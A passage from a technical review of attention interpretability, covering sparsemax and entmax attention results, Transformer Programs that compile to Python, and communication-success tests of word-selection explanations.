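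Transformers with sparse attention in every layer provide a cleaner test of sparse attention than the earlier recurrent models, in which Peters and colleagues mostly changed the attention and output functions together. In English-to-Japanese translation, their model scored 23.84 with sparsemax for both functions, compared with 25.21 for softmax and 26.00 for 1.5-entmax. In Romanian-to-English translation, sparsemax and softmax scored nearly the same (29.20 and 29.12), and 1.5-entmax scored 30.15. When they varied one function at a time, the output function had a much larger effect, with the best alpha at about 1.33.

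Their word-inflection results show the same pattern. With about 1,000 training examples per language, the model that used softmax throughout reached 82.55% accuracy, while every model with a sparse output function scored between 84.88% and 85.03%, whichever attention function it used. The gains over softmax therefore came mainly from sparse outputs.

### What the heads do

Sparse attention weights made it easier to recognise what some heads were doing. Correia, Niculae and Martins looked for three roles in the English-to-German models. Some heads attend to the previous token, others join the pieces of a word that the system has split, and a third type links question words such as "what" to the question mark at the end of the sentence.

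| | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of previous-token heads | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Their median weight on the previous token (%) | 93.5 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| Best score for joining word pieces (%) | at most 80 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| Weight from question words to the question mark (%) | 98.5 | 97.0 | 99.5 |

The clearest difference is in joining word pieces. The other two roles were already easy to see in the softmax model, and the question head in the learned-alpha model had an alpha of 1.05, which makes it almost softmax. Sparsity sharpened these patterns by a few points at most.

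The heads of both sparse models also differed more from one another, as measured by the entropy of their average weights minus the average of their entropies. Part of this may follow from sparsity itself, since two heads that spread their weight over the whole sentence can't differ as much as two heads that each pick a single word.

Correia, Niculae and Martins write that they concentrated on head behaviour "rather than on explanations for predictions". They didn't remove a head to test whether the translation depended on it. Peters and colleagues had offered less evidence for their claim that sparse attention is more interpretable. They gave only the number of words attended to and an example plot.

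### Summarization and the copy head

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, applied sparsemax to a transformer that summarises news articles. The encoder and decoder each had four layers of eight heads. The weights of one head in the decoder's top layer, the copy head, also served as probabilities for copying a word from the article into the summary, which allowed the model to use names missing from its vocabulary.

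With sparsemax in every head, performance collapsed to roughly half the normal score. Keeping softmax in the decoder's top layer prevented this, and so did keeping it in the copy head alone. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) and longest shared sequences (ROUGE-L):

| Heads that use sparsemax | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
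| None | 38.76 | 17.13 | 36.00 |
| None, different random seed | 38.81 | 16.77 | 36.28 |
| All encoder heads | 38.73 | 16.68 | 35.64 |
| All except the decoder's top layer | 38.51 | 16.87 | 35.66 |
| All except the copy head | 38.30 | 16.47 | 35.35 |

In the encoder, sparsemax set 97% of the attention weights to zero with hardly any effect on the scores. The version with a softmax top layer lost 0.25 to 0.34 points against the first baseline, which is about the difference between the two baselines on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The version with only a softmax copy head lost 0.46 to 0.66 points, which may be a small but real drop.

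Baan and colleagues suspect that sparsemax interferes with the computation of the training loss or with the sampling of out-of-vocabulary words, but left this for later work. The loss is a likely cause. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word, and for a name outside the vocabulary, that probability comes entirely from the copy head. If sparsemax gives the name zero weight, the loss is infinite, or very large if the software caps it, and no gradient passes through the zero to correct it. Peters and colleagues avoided this problem in their sparse output layers by using a loss that stays finite when the correct word has zero probability. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about sparse attention in ordinary heads, whose weights only mix vectors.

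### Removing heads

To test interpretability, Baan and colleagues also measured how strongly each head concentrated on certain parts of speech, on names or on neighbouring words, and then switched heads off one at a time. In the softmax model, only the copy head made a statistically significant difference to ROUGE-1 when switched off. One head attended mainly to place names, which seems useful for news, but the summaries were no worse without it. A second model trained with a different seed did not develop such a head.

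The sparsemax model, which kept softmax in the top decoder layer, had more specialised heads than the softmax model. More of its heads also mattered individually, and switching off any one of nine significantly changed its score. But more of its heads could be removed together. Baan and colleagues gave each encoder head and each source-attending decoder head an adjustable gate and retrained each model with a penalty for open gates. The softmax model could lose 34 of these 64 heads with little effect on its scores, and the sparsemax model could lose 43. All eight heads that still used softmax survived, so only 13 of the 56 sparsemax heads remained. About half of the surviving encoder heads attended to neighbouring words, and another attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

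This led Baan and colleagues to question whether sparsity makes attention more transparent. But switching off a head shows whether the trained model relies on it, while pruning with retraining shows whether the other heads can learn to replace it. A replaceable head may still have mattered in the original model, so the nine heads are the more relevant result for explaining a given model, and they favour sparsemax. Even so, with only nine important heads out of dozens, most of the attention weights have no demonstrated effect on the summary, and the experiment didn't test whether the words a head attended to influenced any particular sentence.

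### Long inputs

More recent work on sparse transformers aims instead to keep models accurate on texts much longer than those they were trained on. Suppose one word has a score of 3 and all the others have 0. Softmax gives that word a weight of 0.17 among 100 words but only 0.002 among 10,000. With 1.5-entmax, its weight is 1 in both cases because its score is more than 2 above the others.

Vasylenko and colleagues call the first effect dispersion. They divide the entropy of the weights by $\log n$, its maximum for $n$ words, and prove that under softmax this ratio approaches 1 as the text grows, if the scores stay within fixed bounds. The weights then become nearly uniform. Under entmax the ratio stays at or below some $\beta < 1$ if the number of words with non-zero weight grows no faster than $n^\beta$. Entmax does not always meet this condition. If the top word led by only 1 in the example,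 1.5-entmax would give all 10,000 words some weight, although the top word would still keep 0.26.

Entmax with a fixed scale can drop relevant words when a text is long. If the scores of $n$ words are random and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between the highest and lowest grows as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. With $\sigma = 1$, the gap is about 5.8 for 64 words and 9.4 for 65,536, but at any length a word is guaranteed zero weight once its score is 2 below the highest. Adaptive-scalable entmax counters this by scaling the scores with a learned, length-dependent factor, which each head computes separately for every word. For these random scores, a factor proportional to $(\log n)^{-0.5}$ cancels the growth exactly.

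To test recall, Vasylenko and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on 64-token sequences containing keys and values, and asked for the values of several keys. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token texts. In the needle test, these models must find one item planted in a long text. Perplexity measures how poorly they predict the next token, so lower is better. Scaled softmax multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with sequence length.

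| | Recall, 4,096 tokens (%) | Recall, 16,384 (%) | Recall, 65,536 (%) | Needle, 8K (%) | Needle, 16K (%) | Perplexity on preprints, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 12.71 |
| Scaled softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 12.31 |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 10.07 |
| Adaptive-scalable entmax | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.01 |

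Plain entmax was less accurate than softmax in recall at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, and it failed the needle test at 16K almost as completely as softmax did. Adding the scaling factor corrected both problems. This fits the explanation that entmax without scaling drops relevant words, although Vasylenko and colleagues say it may sometimes spread attention too widely instead. In perplexity, however, plain entmax already had nearly all of the scaled version's advantage over softmax.

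Sparse attention doesn't always perform best on sequences longer than those in training. When copying sequences 64 times the training length, scaled softmax reached 95.8%, compared with 86.6% for adaptive entmax and 85.5% for softmax. In sorting, every method failed completely at eight times the training length. The language models performed about equally well on short texts, so adaptive entmax didn't clearly reduce accuracy there.

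These models also represented word order in an unusual way. Half the heads received no information about position, and the other half subtracted from each score a penalty that grew with distance. With softmax, such a penalty gradually reduces the weight on more distant words, but with entmax it creates a cutoff beyond which every weight is exactly zero. A zero in the heads with this penalty is a poor guide to relevance, because it may mean only that the word is far away.

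Whether entmax beats softmax can depend on the position encoding. In *AdaSplash-2*, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models with alpha fixed at 1.5 and tested them on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, at lengths from 4K to 32K. Entmax averaged 2 to 7 points more than softmax with the mixed encoding, but 2 to 6 points less with RoPE, the rotation-based encoding standard in the LLaMA architecture they used.

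The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the mixed encoding at 8K, entmax scored 48.3% at finding the most frequent words, against 26.3% for softmax. On one of the harder needle tests, however, entmax scored only 4.6%, against 38.6% for softmax. Someone who wants sparse weights to help explain a model may therefore also have to change its position encoding, and may still lose accuracy on some kinds of retrieval.

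The main experiments in both papers measure accuracy, perplexity and speed. They don't test whether the attention weights explain an output.

### Computing cost

In 2019, the translation transformers with 1.5-entmax trained at 90% of the speed of those with softmax, and those with learned alphas trained at 75%. Softmax then became much faster with FlashAttention, a program for graphics processors that works through a text in blocks and never stores the full grid of weights. This suits softmax because its normalising sum can be accumulated block by block. The entmax threshold depends on which words end up with non-zero weight, so finding it takes repeated passes over the scores.

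*AdaSplash* (2025) narrowed the gap with a faster search for the threshold and by skipping blocks in which every weight is zero. It still needed several passes. AdaSplash-2 reduces the search to one or two correction steps with a better starting point:

1. Find the highest score, then rescale and shift all the scores so that the highest becomes 1. Any word now below 0 is certain to get zero weight.
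2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into eight bins and count the scores in each. Round every score down to the lower edge of its bin and solve for the threshold from these counts alone.
3. Correct the threshold using the real scores, and record which blocks contain non-zero weights.
4. Compute the weighted averages from those blocks only.

With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 and an alpha of 1.5, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.55. The bins give a first estimate of 0.200 for the threshold, and one correction step raises it to 0.2722, close to the exact value of 0.2725. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that the first estimate is off by less than the width of a bin and is never too high, so it can't wrongly exclude a word.

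The program can skip a block of 64 by 64 positions only if all 4,096 of its weights are zero, so scattered zeros make an explanation shorter without saving time. On one A6000 graphics card, a training step took no longer than with FlashAttention-2 once more than about 60% of the blocks were empty, and less than half as long at the highest sparsity. Large empty regions became more common in the billion-parameter model as texts got longer.

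The speedup comes from the backward pass of training, which can skip every empty block. The forward pass is still slower than with softmax, though the gap narrows on long texts. A trained model needs only forward passes, so it would run more slowly than one with softmax. Gonçalves and colleagues leave a version optimised for running trained models to future work.

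## Transformers with hard attention that convert to program code

In a transformer with sparse attention, a head can still attend to several positions at once, and every head adds its result to the same vector, so later layers receive a mixture that is hard to separate. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) presents a transformer that avoids both problems. Each ordinary head attends to exactly one position and writes its result to its own slot. After training, a fixed procedure translates the network into Python code.

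The design builds on RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues did the reverse, converting weights learned from data into a program.

### Named variables and predicates

The vector at each position of an ordinary transformer is a long list of numbers with no individual meaning. A Transformer Program divides this vector into named variables, each with one of $k$ possible values. It starts with two variables, the token and its position. The network stores each value as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. With $k = 6$ and values numbered from 0, the value 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

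A head reads three of these variables. It compares the query, taken from the current position, with the key at every position, and copies the value from the position that matches. A predicate defines what counts as a match. It is a $k \times k$ table $W$ with exactly one 1 in each row, so each query value looks for a single key value. The score of position $j$ for a query at position $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = q_i^\top W k_j$$

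which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If several positions match, the head takes the nearest. If none does, it takes the first position, which holds a start marker. The head then appends the copied value as a new variable, and nothing overwrites the older ones.

### A previous-token head by hand

In one task from Friedman and colleagues, letters and numbers alternate and the sequence ends with a letter. The model must output the number that followed that letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For "a 1 b 2 a", the answer is 1. Their trained model, with two layers and one attention head per layer, answered every test sequence correctly.

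The head in the first layer learned to use position as both query and key, and the token as value. Its predicate pairs each position with the one before. At position 2, the query is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which picks out the row (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) of the predicate. Only the key at position 1 matches that row, so the head copies the token "a". The rule in words is "copy the token from the previous position", and as code it looks roughly like this:

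```
def matches(query_position, key_position):
    if query_position == 1: return key_position == 0
    if query_position == 2: return key_position == 1
    if query_position == 3: return key_position == 2
    ...
```

The head in the second layer uses the token as query and the previous-token head's output as key, and its predicate pairs each letter with itself. At position 5 the token is "a", so the head attends to position 2, where the previous token was also "a", and copies "1". In general, the head copies the nearest earlier token that came straight after the current letter.

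| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
| Previous-token head | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |
| Second-layer head | start | start | start | start | start | 1 |

In the learned code, the previous-token head at position 9 looks up position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, because sequences end at position 9 and no later position attends to it.

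Larger programs also have numerical heads, which count the matching positions instead of copying from one of them, and feed-forward layers, which become lookup tables that take two variables and return a third. A final linear layer scores each possible answer by adding up learned weights for all the variables, and the program outputs the answer with the highest score.

### Training with Gumbel-Softmax

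Which variables a head reads and where the 1s in its predicate go are discrete choices, so no gradient passes through them. Friedman and colleagues trained them with Gumbel-Softmax, a differentiable stand-in for a discrete choice described in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). Each option $i$ has a score $z_i$ that training can adjust. Suppose we add random noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to each score, with $u_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and take the option with the highest sum. Each option then wins with exactly its softmax probability. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the noise but replaces the last step with a softmax:

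$$y_i = \frac{\exp((z_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a single choice. Take scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 and noise of −0.19, 0.67 and 0.37. The sums are 0.81, 1.47 and 0.47, so the second option wins this draw:

| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
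| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

Each $y_i$ changes smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation works without the sampled loss estimates of REINFORCE. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training and treated the choice of position in the same way. After training, they removed the noise and kept the highest-scoring option for each choice. The Python program computes exactly what this discrete network computes.

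The program may not match the network before that last step. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes a model for adding numbers that got 90.50% of complete answers right while its choices were still soft. The program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16% right. After further training towards discrete choices, accuracy was 56.12%. At a high temperature, a head can read a mixture of several variables, and later components may come to depend on it even though the final program can't contain it.

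### Accuracy on algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues used seven tasks with sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks, and reported the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues retrained models on the same tasks and on addition of numbers with up to two digits, and also reported how often the whole answer was correct. The scores are percentages for the best models found in a search. The last column gives the length of the 2023 programs after automatic shortening.

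| Task | Tokens right, 2023 | Tokens right, 2026 | Complete answers right, 2026 | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 160 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 635 |
| Reverse | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 713 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 733 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 423 |
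| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 666 |
| Addition | – | 75.1 | 2.7 | – |

The last two rows show how much token accuracy can overstate performance. Accuracy also varied widely between seeds, which the results for the best models don't show. For counting equally frequent tokens, complete-answer accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%.

Standard transformers beat Transformer Programs on most of the seven tasks, except the two counting tasks, probably because numerical heads have counting built in. Most programs lost some accuracy when Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length from 8 to 16, and more when they also raised the vocabulary from 8 to 16. Standard transformers got worse too, but more slowly, and in the hardest setting they were more than 50 points ahead.

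Much of this gap seems to come from training. Reversing a sequence takes only two heads and a lookup table. One head finds the end marker, which gives the length, the table subtracts the current position from the length, and the other head fetches the token at the resulting position. At length 16, a model of this size trained from random values got about 24% of tokens right. When Friedman and colleagues set the heads' variables and predicates and the table's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%. Leaving just one of these settings random often lowered accuracy sharply, for example to between 18% and 40% with a random predicate in the second layer.

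A discrete program makes some errors easier to find and fix. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs got every sampled test sequence right but answered "six" for a sequence of seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted seven correctly, but the final layer had no label for "seven" because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all of which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. Such checks quickly become slow as inputs get longer. On the task of counting equally frequent tokens, an automatic verifier took about 100 minutes at a total length of seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours.

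### Named entities and text classification

Named entity recognition means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. For this task, Friedman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 14,000 news sentences, starting from the same pretrained word vectors. They also tested four text classification datasets: question types (TREC), film reviews (MR), subjective versus objective sentences (Subj) and news topics (AG). Lai-Dang, Kang and Son later reran both models in *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025). The simple baseline gives each word its most common tag in entity recognition, and classifies texts by their words, ignoring word order.

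| | Entities (F1) | TREC | MR | Subj | AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 66.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Standard transformer, 2023 | 70.5 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Transformer Program, 2023 | 76.1 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Standard transformer, 2025 rerun | 66.6 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Transformer Program, 2025 rerun | 75.8 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |

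The Transformer Program clearly beat the standard transformer on named entities in both 2023 and the rerun, by 5.6 and 9.2 points. But the standard transformer is a weak baseline here, since in the rerun it barely beat a method that ignores context. On MR, Subj and AG, word counts alone come within about two points of the best model, so these datasets hardly test attention. Attention does help on TREC, where the Transformer Program scored 3.0 points below the standard transformer in 2023 and 0.8 above it in the rerun. These results show no consistent loss of accuracy, but they cover only small models and texts of at most 64 words.

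### Reading the longer programs

A vocabulary of 10,000 words is too large for each word to have its own value, so the model describes a word by several variables and learns which words share a value. In the named entity model, each variable has 32 values. One value covers "at", "In" and "Saturday". A head copies this variable from the previous word, and the value raises the score for a place name, which makes sense after "at" or "in". Other values are harder to interpret, such as one shared by "up", "no" and "newsroom".

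The programs learned for algorithmic tasks often don't contain the algorithm a person would write. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines that is more than 99% accurate. One of its heads attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions. If an early position attends to a 1, the final layer raises the score for outputting 1 at the first or second position. The program combines many such rules of thumb, although a person can write a RASP solution with two layers and one head. Friedman and colleagues concede that a complex program is better understood as a collection of readable features than as a single algorithm.

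Lee and colleagues' frequency-ranking programs have over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and lookup components, but the researchers could still trace a single mistake. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. At the second place, a head had correctly counted four 4s. Before the final layer added that count, the scores were 15.89 for answer 3 and 15.80 for answer 4. The count lowered them by 8.58 and 1.45 respectively, to 7.31 and 14.35, so the program chose 4. This explains the mistake exactly but not why those weights usually work, and Lee and colleagues did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

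### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Lai-Dang and colleagues changed training to move gradually from Gumbel-Softmax to a noisy sparsemax, and made both kinds of head more flexible. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8% at counting equally frequent tokens, and from 76.4% to 80.8% at frequency ranking. However, the original design had already reached 98.4% on the counting task in 2023, so their baseline was probably undertrained. With sequence length and vocabulary size both set to 16, their model got 87.6% of tokens right in sorting but only 59.4% in reversal. Their programs were also shorter. The TREC program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, with accuracy 0.6 points lower.

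An independent test did not reproduce the improvement. Lee and colleagues built their own version of the adaptive design, which averaged 65.0% of tokens correct on frequency ranking over five seeds, compared with 81.8% for the original design. A difference in the code could explain this. Better training examples, together with larger models and other changes to training, helped much more, raising complete-answer accuracy on addition from 2.7% to 76.3%. But Lee and colleagues didn't train standard transformers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gap remains. Their largest models had six layers.

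Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, used numbers instead of categories. Each head of their Discrete Transformer copies a number from one position, and small networks combine two numbers at a time. After training, they tested whether each head always looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent number. A search program then fitted a formula to each small network. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, it gave a correct formula, which simplifies to $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but only 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on a simulation of magnetic motion. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formulas couldn't express, and compared their model with a recurrent network rather than a standard transformer.

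Some ordinary softmax transformers can also be converted to short programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote transformers of up to four layers as equivalent programs, then removed every part that hardly affected the output. For finding the most frequent character, this cut a program from 16 million lines to three. They counted a program as successful if it matched the network's output on at least 90% of inputs. Where the network also handled sequences longer than those in training, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on the tasks and languages where the network did not handle longer sequences. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

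*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents automatic methods for checking programs in C-RASP, a counting version of RASP, and for building them directly from examples. The largest models in this line of work are pretrained models that were not trained to be discrete. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes (2026) had a language model write Python functions that imitate the attention patterns of individual heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and a three-billion-parameter Llama. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these functions raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case. The other heads and all the feed-forward layers were unchanged, so most of each model was not converted to code.

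## Soft, sparse and hard attention compared on the same tasks

The models described so far differ in size, training data and baseline, so one can't rank types of attention by comparing their scores. Treviso and Martins trained versions with soft, sparse and hard attention on the same data, which included SNLI and four text classification datasets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging 19 words. The Yelp reviews average 130 words and have five possible ratings. The AgNews task was to separate world news from business news.

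### Accuracy on five datasets

The softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax classifiers are recurrent networks that differ only in the attention function. The Bernoulli selector is Lei and colleagues' design, and HardKuma is Bastings and colleagues' version. The bag-of-words model is a linear classifier that ignores word order. The table gives test accuracy, with the difference from softmax in brackets:

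| | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.16 | 91.79 | 96.28 | 75.80 | 78.34 |
| 1.5-entmax | 86.11 (−0.05) | 91.72 (−0.07) | 96.30 (+0.02) | 75.72 (−0.08) | 79.20 (+0.86) |
| Sparsemax | 86.27 (+0.11) | 91.52 (−0.27) | 96.37 (+0.09) | 75.72 (−0.08) | 78.78 (+0.44) |
| Bernoulli selector | 81.99 (−4.17) | 86.99 (−4.80) | 95.68 (−0.60) | 70.12 (−5.68) | 79.24 (+0.90) |
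| HardKuma | 84.13 (−2.03) | 91.06 (−0.73) | 96.38 (+0.10) | 74.36 (−1.44) | 85.49 (+7.15) |
| Bag of words | 82.54 (−3.62) | 88.96 (−2.83) | 95.62 (−0.66) | 68.78 (−7.02) | 69.81 (−8.53) |

Sparsemax stays within half a point of softmax on every dataset. The Bernoulli selector loses 4.2 points on SST, 4.8 on IMDB and 5.7 on Yelp. HardKuma loses 2.0, 0.7 and 1.4 points on the same three datasets. On SST and IMDB, the Bernoulli selector does worse than the bag-of-words model, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The models score nearly the same on AgNews, because counting words is almost enough to solve it.

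Treviso and Martins give one score per model, and the smaller differences change on the validation sets. On SST's validation set, sparsemax was 1.2 points behind softmax and HardKuma was 0.9 behind. On IMDB's, HardKuma was 3.8 points behind, compared with 0.7 on the test set. The Bernoulli selector's losses were also larger on the validation sets, at 5.2 points on SST, 8.2 on IMDB and 7.0 on Yelp. These sets favour the attention classifiers somewhat, because Treviso and Martins used them to choose those classifiers' settings.

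On SNLI, both selectors use the stronger decomposable attention, so that column doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by selecting words. HardKuma leads by seven points with fewer than half as many trainable parameters (462,000 against 998,000).

### The communication test

Treviso and Martins also asked how well the selected words convey the model's decision. Their test has three steps:

1. A classifier labels a text.
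2. An explainer picks some of its words, for example those with the largest attention weights. These words, without their order, are the message.
3. A "layperson" who sees only the message guesses which label the classifier gave, whether or not that label was correct.

The communication success rate is the share of texts for which the two labels match:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[L(m_n) = C(x_n)\right]$$

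Here $C(x_n)$ is the classifier's label for text $n$, and $L(m_n)$ is the layperson's guess from message $m_n$. The layperson is either a person or a bag-of-words model trained on such messages. Treviso and Martins kept this model simple because a more powerful one might succeed even with poor explanations. For SNLI, the message contains words from the premise, and the layperson also sees the full hypothesis.

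The fairest comparison keeps the classifier and the number of words fixed. For the softmax classifier, the machine layperson had these success rates (%):

| How the words were chosen | SST (5 words) | IMDB (10) | AgNews (10) | Yelp (10) | SNLI (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradient | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
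| Largest attention weights | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Attention did best on all five datasets, though its lead over erasure was often small. Two of the datasets hardly test the explanations, because ten random words are enough for 92% on AgNews, and the layperson reaches about 74% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone.

Success rates for different classifiers aren't comparable, because each rate is measured against that classifier's own labels. A classifier that always answered "positive" would have a success rate of 100% with any message. On Yelp, the layperson recovered 84.9% of the Bernoulli selector's labels and 81.0% of the softmax classifier's. But the Bernoulli selector was almost six points less accurate, and the layperson's guesses from its messages were also correct less often (66.9% against 70.2%).

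The sparse classifiers and the selectors can also set the length of the message themselves by sending every word with a non-zero weight. They selected these numbers of words on average:

| | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text (premise only for SNLI) | 19 | 280 | 38 | 130 | 14 |
| 1.5-entmax | 4.7 | 28.2 | 5.7 | 60.6 | 13.0 |
| Sparsemax | 2.6 | 12.9 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 8.3 |
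| Bernoulli selector | 6.1 | 39.4 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| HardKuma | 4.8 | 24.2 | 9.7 | 33.2 | 6.4 |

With sparsemax, sending all the words with non-zero attention instead of a fixed number changed the success rate by about a point at most, so the message length doesn't have to be chosen in advance. With 1.5-entmax on SNLI, the message contained nearly the whole premise, and the success rate fell to 77.3%, from 80.2% with four words. A longer message can lower the rate because a layperson who sees every word cannot tell which ones mattered to the classifier.

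Attention beat the gradient much more clearly in a translation experiment. The layperson had to predict a system's next German word from the German words so far and a few words of the English source. It was right 22% of the time with no English words, 35% with the word chosen by gradient and 63% with the word that had the largest softmax weight. Sparse attention didn't lower translation quality either. BLEU was 20.49 with softmax, 21.12 with 1.5-entmax and 20.75 with sparsemax.

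### What people recovered from the words

In the human test, two people per dataset guessed the labels of 200 texts from a shuffled cloud of the selected words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people and the machine layperson matched the classifier on IMDB, and in which people matched the classifier or gave the true label on SNLI. The last row is for an explainer trained together with the machine layperson to maximise success.

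| | IMDB: words | People matched | Machine matched | SNLI: words | People matched | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, largest weights | 5 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 4 | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| Softmax, gradient | 5 | 73.5 | 84.5 | 4 | 65.8 | 76.8 |
| 1.5-entmax, non-zero | 27.2 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 12.9 | 75.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparsemax, non-zero | 12.8 | 87.8 | 92.5 | 8.0 | 72.3 | 85.0 |
| Bernoulli selector | 39.4 | 79.0 | 93.5 | 15.2 | 74.5 | 86.8 |
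| HardKuma | 24.3 | 83.8 | 93.5 | 6.4 | 79.3 | 87.5 |
| Trained explainer | 2.7 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 2.8 | 58.0 | 70.0 |

With 200 texts, differences of two or three points could be chance. The gap between people and the machine is much larger for the Bernoulli selector. From the selector's messages on IMDB, the machine recovered 93.5% of the labels and people recovered 79.0%. The machine trains on thousands of such messages, so it can learn to use words that mean little to a person. The two people also agreed with each other less on these messages than on any others from IMDB.

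On SNLI, people who saw the sparsemax messages gave the true label 85.0% of the time but the classifier's label only 72.3% of the time. They were evidently solving the task themselves rather than working out what the model had done. On IMDB, the softmax classifier is right 91.8% of the time, so someone who ignored the model and always gave the true label would match the classifier more often than the 89.3% in the table. A high success rate therefore shows mainly that the selected words are enough to find the right answer. It is weak evidence about how the model reached its own answer, particularly when that answer was wrong.

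Language models in the layperson's role have the same weakness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used test sets in which the classifier was wrong on half the examples, so always giving the true label would score 50%. A language model that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little to the score. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels, the best-scoring "explanation" named the class behind each label.

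The trained explainer shows how far the success rate can rise without better explanations. On SNLI, the machine reading its messages recovered 93.5% of the labels, while people recovered only 58.0%, so the two networks had probably developed something like a private code. Treviso and Martins had tried to prevent this by banning words such as "the" and "of" and by showing the explainer the classifier's label only 20% of the time. On IMDB's validation set, the success rate was 93.0% when the explainer never saw the label and 99.9% when it always did, but the entropy of the chosen words, a measure of their variety, fell from 6.16 to 3.72. Treviso and Martins conclude that the success rate doesn't capture the quality of an explanation.

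*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) makes a similar objection to the test and suggests that such restrictions probably solve only part of the problem. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction. It splits the cases by whether the explanation alone gives away the model's answer, measures how much the explanation helps in each group, and averages the two results with equal weight. *Evaluating Explanations* doubts that this average solves the problem when trivial explanations leak the label.

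### Image mosaics with a known answer

With ordinary text, nobody knows for certain which words a correct label depends on. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) introduces a task in which the parts of the input that determine the label are known. The task uses images, so its results may not carry over to language.

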